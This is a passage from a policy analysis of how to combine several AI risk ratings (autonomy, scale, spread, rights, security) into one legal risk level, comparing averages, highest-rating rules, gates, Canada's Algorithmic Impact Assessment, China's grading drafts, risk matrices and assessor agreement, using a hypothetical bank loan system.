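The loan system is rated 3 for autonomy, 2 for scale, 3 for spread, 3 for human rights, and 1 for both security and social safety. A law needs a single risk level, but Vietnam's AI law has no rule for combining several ratings into one. The choice of rule matters because common methods put the same system at different levels.

### What each factor contributes

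The effects on rights, security and social safety describe the harm, scale and spread its amount, and autonomy the chance that somebody catches it in time. In an ideal calculation these parts multiply:

expected harm = n × k × e × (1 − c) × s

Here n is the number of people who could suffer the error, k is the number of organisations that repeat the same fault, e is the error rate, c is the share of errors that people catch in time, and s is the severity of one error. The loan system decides on 300,000 creditworthy applicants a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them, and loan officers catch about 4% of those errors. If the two other lenders that use the model were the same size, had the same error rate and caught the same share of errors, there would be 300,000 × 3 × 0.02 × 0.96, or 17,280, uncaught wrongful refusals a year, and this number is then multiplied by s.

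When factors are multiplied, one very small value can make the result small. If reviewers caught every error, no harm would remain, however many people the system affected. Assessors can rarely do this calculation because there is no agreed number for s. Adding the ratings instead, as if every factor counted equally, causes two problems.

The same fact can raise more than one rating. If a bank has almost no staff to review refusals, the autonomy rating rises because few cases get a review, and the rights rating rises because refused applicants have almost nobody to appeal to. Security and social safety also overlap, so the calculations below treat them as one factor and use the higher of the two ratings.

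The other problem is that low ratings can offset a high one. Suppose an immigration office uses a tool that recommends which residence permits to cancel. The tool rates 2 for autonomy because an officer makes each decision, 1 for scale because it covers 3,000 people a year, and 2 for spread because no other office uses it. It rates 1 for security and social safety, but 4 for rights, because a wrongful deportation can permanently break up a family. Its average is 2.0, the same as that of a system that rates 2 on every factor.

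### A weighted average

A weighted average multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. With equal weights, the loan system's average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2.4. If, for illustration, medium begins at 1.5 and high at 2.5, the system is medium-risk. "Medium" here means only that the average falls between those boundaries, whereas in Vietnamese law the medium level is for systems that may confuse or manipulate users.

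The main advantage of an average is that it uses every rating, so an organisation gets some credit for any improvement. If the bank reduced its spread rating to 2, for instance, the average would fall to 2.2.

But the level can depend on choices that have little to do with the system:

| Change to the calculation | Sum | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 ÷ 5 | 2.4 | Medium |
| One million applicants a year, so scale is 3 | 13 ÷ 5 | 2.6 | High |
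| Rights count double | 15 ÷ 6 | 2.5 | High |
| Security and social safety count separately | 13 ÷ 6 | 2.2 | Medium |
| Both count separately, with one million applicants | 14 ÷ 6 | 2.3 | Medium |

Growth to one million applicants makes the loan system high-risk, which is reasonable enough because wrongful refusals would rise from 6,000 to 15,000 a year. But a bank with 999,999 applicants would stay at medium risk. If security and social safety are rated separately, the same growth no longer changes the level, because the system gets a second rating of 1. A provider that wanted a lower level could therefore argue for adding factors on which its product is harmless.

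### The highest rating

Under a highest-rating rule, the worst rating sets the risk level. If 1 means low, 2 means medium, and 3 or 4 means high, the loan system is high-risk. This rule requires no weights, and no number of low ratings can offset a serious effect.

The rule works badly when it covers all the factors, because autonomy, scale and spread are not harms. A spam filter that sorts the email of 20 million people with no human review rates 4 for autonomy and 4 for scale. That makes it high-risk, although its mistakes are usually no worse than misplacing a newsletter. Limiting the rule to rights, security and social safety solves this, but then a system that decides ten million cases on its own can get the same level as one that only gives advice on fifty cases.

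A highest-rating rule also becomes stricter as the list of factors grows. If a system has a one-in-five chance of rating 3 or more on each of five unrelated factors, it has a 67% chance of doing so on at least one. With ten factors, the chance is 89%. If the list keeps growing, nearly every system becomes high-risk, and inspectors cannot use the level to decide which to visit first.

### A gate

A gate is a condition that determines the risk level by itself. For instance, a gate could classify a system as high-risk if its use is on an official list or it rates 4 for rights, security or social safety.

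The EU and Vietnam both use lists this way. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets Article 6 of the AI Act, to help companies and authorities apply the EU's test consistently. Article 6 has an exception for listed uses that pose no significant risk. According to a summary by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka (*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*), the guidelines include examples of systems that qualify for the exception and systems that don't. A system that only does a narrow procedural task may qualify, but no system that profiles people does. The loan system profiles people, so it would be high-risk in the EU.

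Gates are quick and predictable, and they prevent a small user base from offsetting a grave harm. However, they assign no level to systems that meet none of the conditions, so those systems need another rule. Lists can also be wrong. In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) argues that legislators fixed the EU Act's categories with little empirical evidence and without weighing benefits against risks. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, supported the research, but the point about evidence is fair because outsiders can check a rating against its evidence more easily than they can check a legislature's choice of uses.

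The three rules give these results for the invented systems:

| System | Autonomy | Scale | Spread | Rights | Security and social safety | Average | Highest rating | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan system | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.4, medium | 3, high | High, as a listed use |
| Permit tool | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.0, medium | 4, high | High, for its grave effect |
| Spam filter | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.6, high | 4, high | Leaves the level open |

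The average puts the spam filter above the permit tool, which very few people would accept.

### A model of interacting factors

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the EU's categories depend on broad areas of use and overlook how risk factors combine in a particular place. They borrow a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and from later research that extended it. The model has four parts:

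- Hazard: the source of possible harm, such as biased data or an opaque model.
- Exposure: the people, property and rights within its reach.
- Vulnerability: whatever makes them likely to suffer, such as poverty or weak supervision.
- Response: the safeguards that already exist.

Each part has several causes, which may add to the total independently, combine to produce an effect that none would have alone, or trigger one another in a chain. In the loan system, a model that undervalues irregular income does much more damage to a market trader who has no other lender. If the bank also reports refusals to a shared register, one refusal can lead to another.

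The assessor estimates the likelihood of harm from the hazard and response ratings, and its severity from the hazard, exposure and vulnerability ratings. A table with five grades of likelihood and five of severity then gives one of the EU's four risk levels: minimal, limited, high or unacceptable.

The assessor finally checks whether that level is proportionate, using the version of Alexy's formula that includes the general weight of each principle:

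W = (I × Wx) ÷ (C × Wy)

I measures how strongly the restrictions at that level interfere with a value the system serves, and C measures the importance of protecting a competing value. Wx and Wy are the general weights of the two values. Novelli and colleagues suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is acceptable and that any other result is a reason to change the level.

Their example is a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Suppose the table rates it unacceptable, which means a ban. The ban interferes with public safety at a strength of 16, and safety has a weight of 4. The competing principle is culpability, roughly that courts should punish people only for their own guilt, and both its weight and its importance here are 4. The result is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4, so the ban just passes. If the importance of culpability were rated one step lower, at 2, the result would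 be 8 and the ban would be too strict, so whether courts could use the program would depend on that one rating.

The model's main strength is that the same product can receive different risk levels in different places. A lending system is less dangerous in a city with twenty competing banks and a good complaints service than in a district with one bank and no complaints service. The other three rules capture this difference only if the assessor has already built it into a rating.

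Its weakness is that the result can depend on how the assessor words the question. Suppose an assessor considers a wrongful refusal a serious harm to a market trader. "Likelihood" could naturally mean the chance that the loan system wrongly refuses a given creditworthy trader, or the chance that it wrongly refuses at least one during the year. The first is 15%, and in the table a serious harm with a likelihood below 20% is a minimal risk. The second is practically 100%, which makes the risk unacceptable.

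Novelli and colleagues accept that assessing risk in this much detail could complicate the Act's procedures and at first deter companies from using AI. They suggest that EU institutions name the main risk factors for each listed use, so that assessors have less to decide. They also think the model is more practical for reviewing a provisional high-risk classification, or for a company's own risk management, than for replacing the EU's categories.

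### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada has gone furthest in turning risk into points. Federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether somebody receives a benefit. The current version, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of points |
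|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. They carry up to 77 points. The department then works out the level in four steps:

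1. It adds up the points for risk, which gives the raw impact score.
2. It adds up the points for mitigation.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. It converts the result into a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and 76% or more is Level IV (very high).

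Suppose a project has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the 169 points and therefore Level III. With 62 points for mitigation, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II. With 61 points, it stays at Level III. The riskiest projects remain at Level IV even after the deduction. For example, a project with the full 169 points would still be at 85%.

The level determines what the department must do next, including the kind of peer review and how far people must take part in decisions. Only a new assessment can change the level, so carrying out those measures does not lower it. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and publish the final result. They must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

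The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a benefit claims workload, for example, shows a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score earned no deduction, so the final score was also 30. That put the system at Level 1, which required no peer review and no notice to the people affected. The department used an older version of the tool, so these scores are not directly comparable with today's.

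The method's best feature is that results are published, so a journalist or a refused claimant can see how a department reached its level. But adding points across areas lets low scores in some areas offset a high score in another. A project with the maximum 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31% of the total, which is Level II, "moderate impact". A real project would also get points for its data and design, but it would need about 35 more to reach Level III. Data carries more points than impact, even though bad data matters mainly because of its effects on people.

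The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the fewest points. This makes sense for mitigation questions, because an unconfirmed safeguard should earn no points. On risk questions, however, the rule rewards departments for not investigating, because a department that never investigated a possible harm gets a lower risk score than one that investigated and found it.

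The Secretariat's team calls the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has followed the tool's revisions. Those revisions have included changes to the scoring.

### China's grading framework

China has so far relied on guidance and standards rather than a single AI law. In September 2025 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into technical standards and regulations much faster than the United States would with comparable guidance (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

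Framework 2.0 grades risk by three factors:

1. The use: the sector and setting in which people apply the system.
2. The level of intelligence: how capable the system is.
3. The scale of use.

The result is one of five levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Regulators in each sector are meant to adapt the method to their own field, so a bank regulator could grade lending software differently from how a health regulator grades diagnostic tools. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a formula for combining the three factors. Sheehan and Singer describe the system as high-level and a little bureaucratic.

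The three factors miss how much authority a bank has given its loan system. The system's use is sensitive and its scale is considerable, but its intelligence is modest because a credit model does one narrow task. Level of intelligence is a poor guide to that authority, though it is a reasonable guide to what an agent might do if someone misused it.

Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard. It published a draft on 15 July 2026, and China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, describes a procedure with more steps:

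1. The developer or operator describes the application's use, its task and its intelligence. Tasks include generating content, supporting decisions and controlling something autonomously, and intelligence now covers autonomy as well as capability.
2. It checks for risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.
3. It assesses how probable each risk is and how severe its impact would be.
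4. It assigns one of five levels, from low to extraordinarily major. The highest and strictest applicable level decides.

The last step is an official rule that the highest rating sets the overall risk level. It avoids the first version's fault because it compares risks that already combine probability with severity, and it does not treat autonomy or scale as a harm. The loan system's unequal treatment of market traders would probably set its risk level, even if the software was safe in the other four domains.

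The standard is still a draft, and the consultation runs until 13 September 2027. Chinese standards of this type are usually recommendations, but regulators often use them as a benchmark when enforcing binding laws, according to China Briefing. Companies that know how products are graded can design one for a particular level from the start. They could do this by adding real human oversight, or by merely describing an autonomous product as decision support.

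TC260 has since replaced Framework 2.0 with version 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported its release on 14 September, with updated risk categories and countermeasures. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps an appendix on grading principles and has a separate one on managing the risks of AI agents.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Canada's points, China's draft levels and the table that Novelli and colleagues use all depend on sorting risks into grades. A table that combines grades of likelihood with grades of severity is called a risk matrix. The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 paper by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox showed that a matrix can give the same grade to risks of very different sizes and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

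For example, suppose an assessor labels the yearly chance of harm 2 if it is 1% to 10%, 3 if it is 10% to 50%, and 4 if it is higher. The assessor labels the loss 2 if it is $1,000 to $10,000, 3 if it is $10,000 to $100,000, and 4 if it is higher, and then multiplies the two labels.

| System | Chance of harm | Loss | Labels multiplied | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $2,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $1,200 |
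| B | 5% | $500,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | $25,000 |
| C | 12% | $12,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $1,440 |

Systems A and B have the same score, although B's expected loss is about 21 times A's. System C has the highest score, but its expected loss is only a seventeenth of B's.

The arithmetic fails because the ratings show order but not size. On the scale used here for people affected, a system that reaches 10,000 people rates 2 and one that reaches ten million rates 4, so the rating doubles while the number of people rises a thousandfold.

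Averages have the same defect. With the grades numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, the loan system averages 2.4 and the permit tool 2.0. If an assessor numbers the same four grades 1, 2, 4 and 16, the values Novelli and colleagues give to their grades of importance, the order reverses, with the loan system at 3.0 and the permit tool at 4.4. No fact about either system shows which set of numbers is right.

Matrices do worst when frequent harms are mild and rare harms are grave. This pattern is common with AI, since chatbots often make small mistakes while wrongful deportations are rare. For example, a matrix might have only two grades each for probability and severity, divided at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rates a risk as low if both values are below 0.5 and medium if one is above. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, with an expected harm (probability times severity)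 of 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated medium, although its expected harm is only 0.035. The same is true if those two values are swapped. An organisation that dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one that chose at random.

The table in *AI Risk Assessment* has this problem too. It rates a major harm with a 19% likelihood as a limited risk and a light harm with a 61% likelihood as a high risk. That order matches expected harm only if a major harm is less than 3.2 times as bad as a light one.

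Defenders of matrices can reply that Cox judges them against probability multiplied by severity, which is not the only reasonable standard. Someone who follows the UN Guiding Principles and deals with the gravest harms first may want to rank a rare death above frequent delays, even if the delays have the higher expected harm. A matrix can make that priority explicit. Assessors who use one also don't have to invent a precise probability for a system that nobody has used yet.

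This supports using matrices to sort risks roughly, but it doesn't justify arithmetic with the labels. Gates and highest-rating rules are more defensible than averages here because they use only the order of the grades, so renumbering the grades in the same order doesn't change the result. A highest-rating rule still assumes that a 3 means something comparable on every factor it covers. That is plausible for rights and social safety, which both describe harm to people, but much less plausible for rights and autonomy.

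### The loan system's level

The loan system is high-risk. If its loans reach the State Bank's threshold, Vietnam's list classifies it as high-risk, and its average rating of 2.4 has no legal effect. The highest-rating rule also makes it high-risk, with good reason, because the system treats market traders unequally. The average makes it medium-risk mainly because a lending system cannot cause a blackout, which does not reduce the harm to traders.

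The list also creates an abrupt cutoff. If the bank used the system only for loans below the threshold and told applicants that an AI system was deciding, the system would not be high-risk under the decree's test. It would not be medium-risk either, because applicants would not be confused about whether they were dealing with AI. The system would drop from high-risk to low-risk even though it still made the same errors.

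For systems that no list covers, an assessor could start from the harm and let the other factors adjust the level. This is one possible version:

| Highest rating for rights, security or social safety | Risk level |
|---|---|
| 4 | High |
| 3 | High if autonomy, scale or spread is 3 or more; otherwise medium |
| 2 | Medium if autonomy, scale or spread is 3 or more; otherwise low |
| 1 | Medium if scale is 4; otherwise low |

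The loan system is high-risk under this rule whether it has 400,000 applicants or a million, and so is the permit tool. The spam filter is medium-risk, which may seem harsh. The table includes the bottom row because slight harms can add up. For example, a fault that delays ten million people by 20 minutes each wastes 3.3 million hours. A legislature could reasonably set different thresholds, but the table needs no weights, and a harmless rating cannot offset a grave one.

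Under this rule, the bank could lower the system to medium risk in two ways. It could lower both the autonomy and spread ratings, or it could correct the way the model treats irregular income so that the rights rating fell to 2. Correcting the model would help the traders most directly. Full review by credit officers would not be enough, even if they caught most errors and autonomy fell to 2, because spread would still be 3.

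### What the assessor should record

A level on its own tells a later reader very little. The assessor should write down the rule and its boundaries before rating anything, then keep the ratings and the evidence for them with the result. For the loan system, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | High |
| What decided it | The entry for automatic credit decisions on Vietnam's list |
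| Ratings | Autonomy 3, scale 2, spread 3, rights 3, security 1, social safety 1 |
| Figures behind them | 400,000 applicants; 8% of cases reviewed; 6,000 wrongful refusals; error rates of 15% for traders and 1.1% for others; three lenders on one model |
| Results under other rules | Medium by average (2.4), high by highest rating |
| Not known | How many refused applicants would have repaid; how far the three lenders' errors coincide |
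| Reasons to classify again | Loans fall below the threshold; applications approach one million; the system gains access to payments; another lender adopts the model |

Disagreement between rules is worth recording because it shows that the risk level depends on the method. There is no point in disputing the weights when every rule gives the same level. For the loan system the rules differ, and an inspector can go straight to the rating that causes the difference, which is the 1 for security and social safety.

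Unknown answers should be listed on a separate line and, unlike in Canada, should not lower the score. Under this rule, the loan system's spread rating stays at 3 for now, which gives the bank a reason to pay for a test of shared errors.

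## Checking whether assessors agree

The loan system's ratings come from one assessor. A second assessor with the same documents might rate its effect on rights 2 instead of 3. Under the rule that starts from the most serious harm, the system would then be medium-risk instead of high-risk. An organisation can find out how often this happens by having several people classify the same systems independently.

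### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Each assessor receives identical files and definitions and rates every system before seeing anyone else's answers. The test needs a batch of files, because two people can easily agree on a single one by luck. Suppose two assessors decide whether each of 50 systems is high-risk:

| | Second assessor: high | Second assessor: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
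| First assessor: high | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First assessor: not high | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 systems, or 80%. But each calls 30% of the systems high-risk, so if they had assigned those labels at random they would still have agreed on 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

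Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. With only 50 files, this is a rough estimate, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.79.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They agreed on 97% of the records about whether the response involved protections against conflicts of interest, but kappa was only 0.17. Between them, the annotators put ten records in that category, and they agreed on only one of the ten. If high-risk systems made up only a few per cent of the files, assessors could likewise agree on most files but rarely on which systems are high-risk.

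Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.61 or more as "substantial" agreement, though this is a convention, not a legal standard. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the EU AI Act into three categories and reached 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters. Kappa for individual pairs and categories ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, so two raters can read part of the law quite differently even when the overall figure is good. A weighted kappa suits a four-point scale better because it treats a 1 against a 4 as a worse disagreement than a 2 against a 3.

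To find which factor causes a difference in the level, the organisation can replace one assessor's ratings with the other's, one at a time. Suppose two assessors rate the loan system as follows:

| Factor | First assessor | Second assessor | Level if the second adopts the first's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | Still medium |
| Scale | 2 | 2 | – |
| Spread | 3 | 3 | – |
| Rights | 3 | 2 | High |
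| Security and social safety | 1 | 1 | – |
| Resulting level | High | Medium | |

The two assessors disagree about autonomy and rights, but only the rights rating changes the risk level. The organisation can ask each assessor for their reasons. The first may have used the 15% error rate for market traders and the second the 2% rate for everyone. In that case, a clearer definition would settle the disagreement. If both used the same figure and still differ about how serious a wrongful refusal is, better wording probably won't help.

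### Early trials with the public

Most of the direct evidence on these factors is several years old. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports an experiment at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with 361 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. They made 1,831 classifications from short descriptions, each using one of four frameworks. Three covered only autonomy and impact, and the fourth, an early version of the OECD's, covered nine properties. Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of participants chose the same level.

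Participants found autonomy harder to rate than impact. Using the most successful two-factor framework, they rated impact consistently for five of eight systems but autonomy for only two. That framework named its autonomy levels "action", "decision" and "perception", after what the system does without a person. These names worked better than "high", "medium" and "low". A one-page summary of the levels also helped.

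The share of participant pairs who agreed ranged from 94% on the impact of a missile defence system to 28% on the autonomy of two image-analysis tools. The 28% figure comes from a framework with four autonomy levels, so people choosing at random would have agreed about 25% of the time.

Participants could also agree on a wrong answer. Of those who used the nine-property framework, 76% rated the autonomy of a program that predicts harmful drug interactions as medium, while the experts had rated it low.

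These participants were not trained assessors with a full dossier, and they spent less than 11 minutes on the whole survey on average. Eleven US government employees matched the experts on 58% of ratings, slightly more than the public's 52%. Like the public, they rated impact more consistently than autonomy, though eleven people are too few to support firm conclusions.

The OECD (2022) found a similar pattern when it invited people from government, business, civil society and universities to test its framework. It received more than 850 responses, but only 151 were complete classifications of its seven example systems. Consistency here is roughly the share of people who gave the most common answer.

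| Criterion | Possible answers | Average consistency | Consistency for a credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to human rights | 3 | 70% | High |
| Impact on critical activities | 2 | 70% | Low |
| Degree of human involvement | 3 | 58% | Low |
| Level of autonomy | 3 | 56% | Low |

Of the two 70% figures, the one for the question with three possible answers shows stronger agreement, because the most common of three answers may get only a third of the responses, while the most common of two always gets at least half. The last column is the most relevant to the loan system. The 26 people it covers mostly agreed about the system's effect on rights but not about how much it does alone or whether it is critical.

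Experts also seem to disagree about whether credit scoring is critical. Aiken's experts judged a credit-scoring system non-critical, but in the OECD's worked example, disrupting one would affect essential services. An assessor who sided with the OECD might raise the loan system's social safety rating from 1 to 2. That would lift its average from 2.4 to 2.6 and make it high-risk under the averaging rule, but its risk level would stay the same under the rule that starts from the most serious harm.

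### Doubt about the law's wording

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) applied the drafts of the EU Act to 106 systems used in company departments such as marketing and accounting. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, rated 19 of them high-risk and 44 low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited. It could not place the other 42, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. In accounting and finance, seven of the ten systems were unclear.

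Much of the doubt came from a few terms, including "safety component", and from thin descriptions. For example, cameras on a bridge that check passing trains for damage are part of neither the train nor the railway, yet a crack they miss could cause an accident. The review measured one organisation's uncertainty, not disagreement between independent assessors, and its results do not carry over directly to the final Act. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) has since grown to 641 systems. The institute warns that the 2023 analysis did not consider the exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk.

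The difficulty remained with the Act's final text. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a large international company an online questionnaire based on the Act. Eleven classified real projects while researchers watched, and 67 worked alone. Participants still had trouble with the term "safety component", partly because EU machinery law defines it differently. Several misclassified systems because they answered the questions on prohibited practices by considering hypothetical misuse instead of the intended use.

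Only half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone. Of the 67 participants, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. They consulted definitions and worked examples most, and links to the legal text helped least. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, and the European Commission has put a checklist and examples from its draft guidelines online. Each person classified a different system, so the study cannot show how often two of them would have agreed.

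### Language models as assessors

A language model can give a second opinion on a file's classification in seconds. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 classify 138 uses of facial recognition under the EU AI Act. Its answer matched the majority view of three compliance experts in 94.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.92. The experts agreed much less with each other, with a kappa of 0.49. They had seen GPT-4's answer and reasoning before giving their own, and the paper acknowledges that some may simply have gone along with it. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two researchers classified 138 uses of mobile and wearable devices by hand and agreed with a model on 85%.

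*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model on 339 invented scenarios. The model recognised 88% of the high-risk scenarios but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones, and it chose the limited-risk level too often. Another language model wrote the scenarios to fit each level, and legal experts have yet to validate them, so the test partly measures whether two models interpret the Act the same way. Today's leading models would probably score higher.

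Changes in the law can also make a good score misleading. The questions in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) cover the EU AI Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, so they leave out the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July with new deadlines and prohibitions.

A bank can reasonably use a model as an extra assessor if its staff record their own ratings first. Two runs of the same model do not count as two independent assessors. Two different models are not fully independent either, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

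### Incentives when providers rate themselves

Independent assessors may disagree by accident, but a provider has a motive to rate its own product low. Even in the EU, where the legislature set most risk levels in advance, some ratings depend on how likely the particular system is to cause significant harm, as Gasiola and colleagues explain. A provider can get a lower risk level in several ways without changing what its product does.

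A provider can describe its system's purpose narrowly. The loan system's provider might call it a tool that "ranks applications for staff". An inspector would compare the dossier with the sales brochure, the contract and the default settings. The inspector might find that the brochure advertises instant decisions and that automatic refusals are on by default. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, a customer becomes a provider under the EU Act if it changes a system's purpose and thereby makes the system high-risk, so the original provider may be tempted to write a purpose that its customers will predictably exceed.

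The provider or the bank can also add a reviewer in name only. An inspector can check for this using the approval times in the log and the staffing plan, which might leave two officers to approve all 400,000 applications a year. The inspector might also find that the officers' accounts cannot reverse a refusal, or that nobody has tested whether the officers catch planted errors.

Splitting one system into several is harder to judge. The provider could submit the loan system's score, cut-off rule and refusal letters as three products, each of which looks harmless. An inspector would see that all three are sold under one contract at one price, and that the score passes into the rule without anyone checking it. There can be honest doubt about where a system ends, and notes on an early trial for the OECD (2021) list the boundary between a system and its context as an unsolved problem. A practical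 test is whether customers use the parts separately.

A wrong level does not prove bad faith, since the employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study made mistakes with no obvious reason to cheat. Some companies may even rate their systems too high as a precaution, as appliedAI expected them to do in doubtful cases. The direction of the errors is more informative. Suppose inspectors re-rate a batch of files and disagree with the provider's level in 20 of them. If the provider's level was too low in about half of these, unclear criteria are the most likely explanation. If it was too low in 18, chance is a poor explanation, because errors that were equally likely in both directions would produce 18 or more low ratings only about once in 5,000 batches. Kappa would be almost the same in both cases, so inspectors should report the direction separately.

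### The case for self-classification

The provider knows the system best because it has the code, the error rates and the customer list, while an outsider often has only a description. Both Aiken and appliedAI found that missing information made systems harder to classify.

Self-classification is also faster and cheaper for the state. If officials spent ten hours on each of 10,000 new systems a year, they would need about 60 full-time assessors, and every product would have to wait for review. Re-rating a random sample of 300 would take about two assessors. If providers had misclassified 10% of the systems, the sample would give an estimate of roughly 7% to 13%, which is accurate enough to show whether self-classification works.

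In Vietnam, however, such a sample would miss the most important errors. Low-risk systems need no dossier, so a high-risk system that its provider wrongly calls low-risk would never be sampled. An authority could close this gap by requiring providers to keep a one-page record for each low-risk system and produce it on request. This would add some cost for harmless products, but far less than a full dossier would.

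### Records that make a rating checkable

An outsider can check a rating only if the file contains the evidence behind it and the assumptions that connect the two. For the loan system, these might be:

| Factor and rating | Evidence | Assumption to test |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, 3 | Decision log; results of the planted-error test | Officers really examine the 8% of cases marked as reviewed |
| Scale, 2 | Count of separate applicants over 12 months | Repeat applicants count once |
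| Spread, 3 | Supplier's letter naming the other lenders | No further lender has adopted the model |
| Rights, 3 | Error rates by group; the sample of re-examined refusals | Officers can tell who would have repaid |
| Security and social safety, 1 | Permissions; list of services that depend on the system | Personal lending is not an essential service |

Each piece of evidence needs a date and the version of the system it describes, because a log from before a major update may be of little use in assessing the current product. The assessor should also write a sentence or two explaining each rating. Participants in Schnitzer and colleagues' study valued the chance to explain their ratings, especially when they were unsure.

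The file should include both the risk level under a second combination rule and the smallest change that would alter the level. For the loan system, that change is a one-point drop in the rights rating, so an inspector with only one day should start with the error rates for market traders.

If several people rated the system, the file should keep their original answers as well as the agreed result. Without the original answers, readers can't tell how much the assessors disagreed before they discussed their ratings.

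## Which factors lawmakers and critics dispute most

In the Georgetown and OECD trials, people agreed less about a system's autonomy than about its impact. Lawmakers have had similar trouble with autonomy. Vietnam added it to its criteria, dropped it and then brought it back within seven months.

The table rates how contested each factor is, based on whether lawmakers added, dropped or reworded it between drafts, whether they left it undefined, and who objected. "High" means that lawmakers added or dropped the factor and organised groups pressed for opposite results. "Medium" means that the factor stayed in the text but remained vague or drew criticism.

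| Factor | Changes between drafts | Left undefined | Who objected | How contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Vietnam added, dropped and restored it; the EU, Colorado and California rewrote their tests | How much human review is enough | Industry and civil society, in opposite directions | High |
| Capacity to spread | Vietnam dropped its definition of systemic risk; the EU added one | Any measure of spread | Three EU governments against rules for models; AI safety researchers in favour | High |
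| Scale of impact | Vietnam reworded it and dropped a demand for quantitative criteria | How many people are many | Critics of compute thresholds | Medium |
| Human rights | Vietnam kept it but dropped a right to an explanation | How grave an effect must be | Scholars who object to scoring rights | Medium |
| Social safety | Vietnam removed it from the risk levels and kept it in the bans | The term itself | Critics of vague public-order terms | Medium |
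| Security | Vietnam moved it from the top level to the high level | The threshold for harm | Few objected to including it | Low |

These grades are rough because much less is known about who asked for what in Vietnam than in the EU and US, where lobbying over the laws was largely public.

### Vietnam's drafts and final law

The National Assembly of Vietnam's draft Artificial Intelligence Law of 6 October 2025 had four risk levels, the highest being "unacceptable". It required classification to be based on scientific evidence, the intended use and the possible consequences, but did not mention autonomy. Under a new draft four days later, classifiers were to consider a system's "degree of autonomy, learning capability, and scope of impact", as translated in Apolat Legal's *Classification of artificial intelligence systems under the Draft Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025).

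The top level also changed between the drafts of 6 and 10 October. The earlier draft covered serious and irreparable effects on human rights, national security, social order and safety, ethics, and culture. The later one left out ethics and culture, which would have been even harder to rate. It also extended the bans from commercial use or use with a large-scale impact to use in any form.

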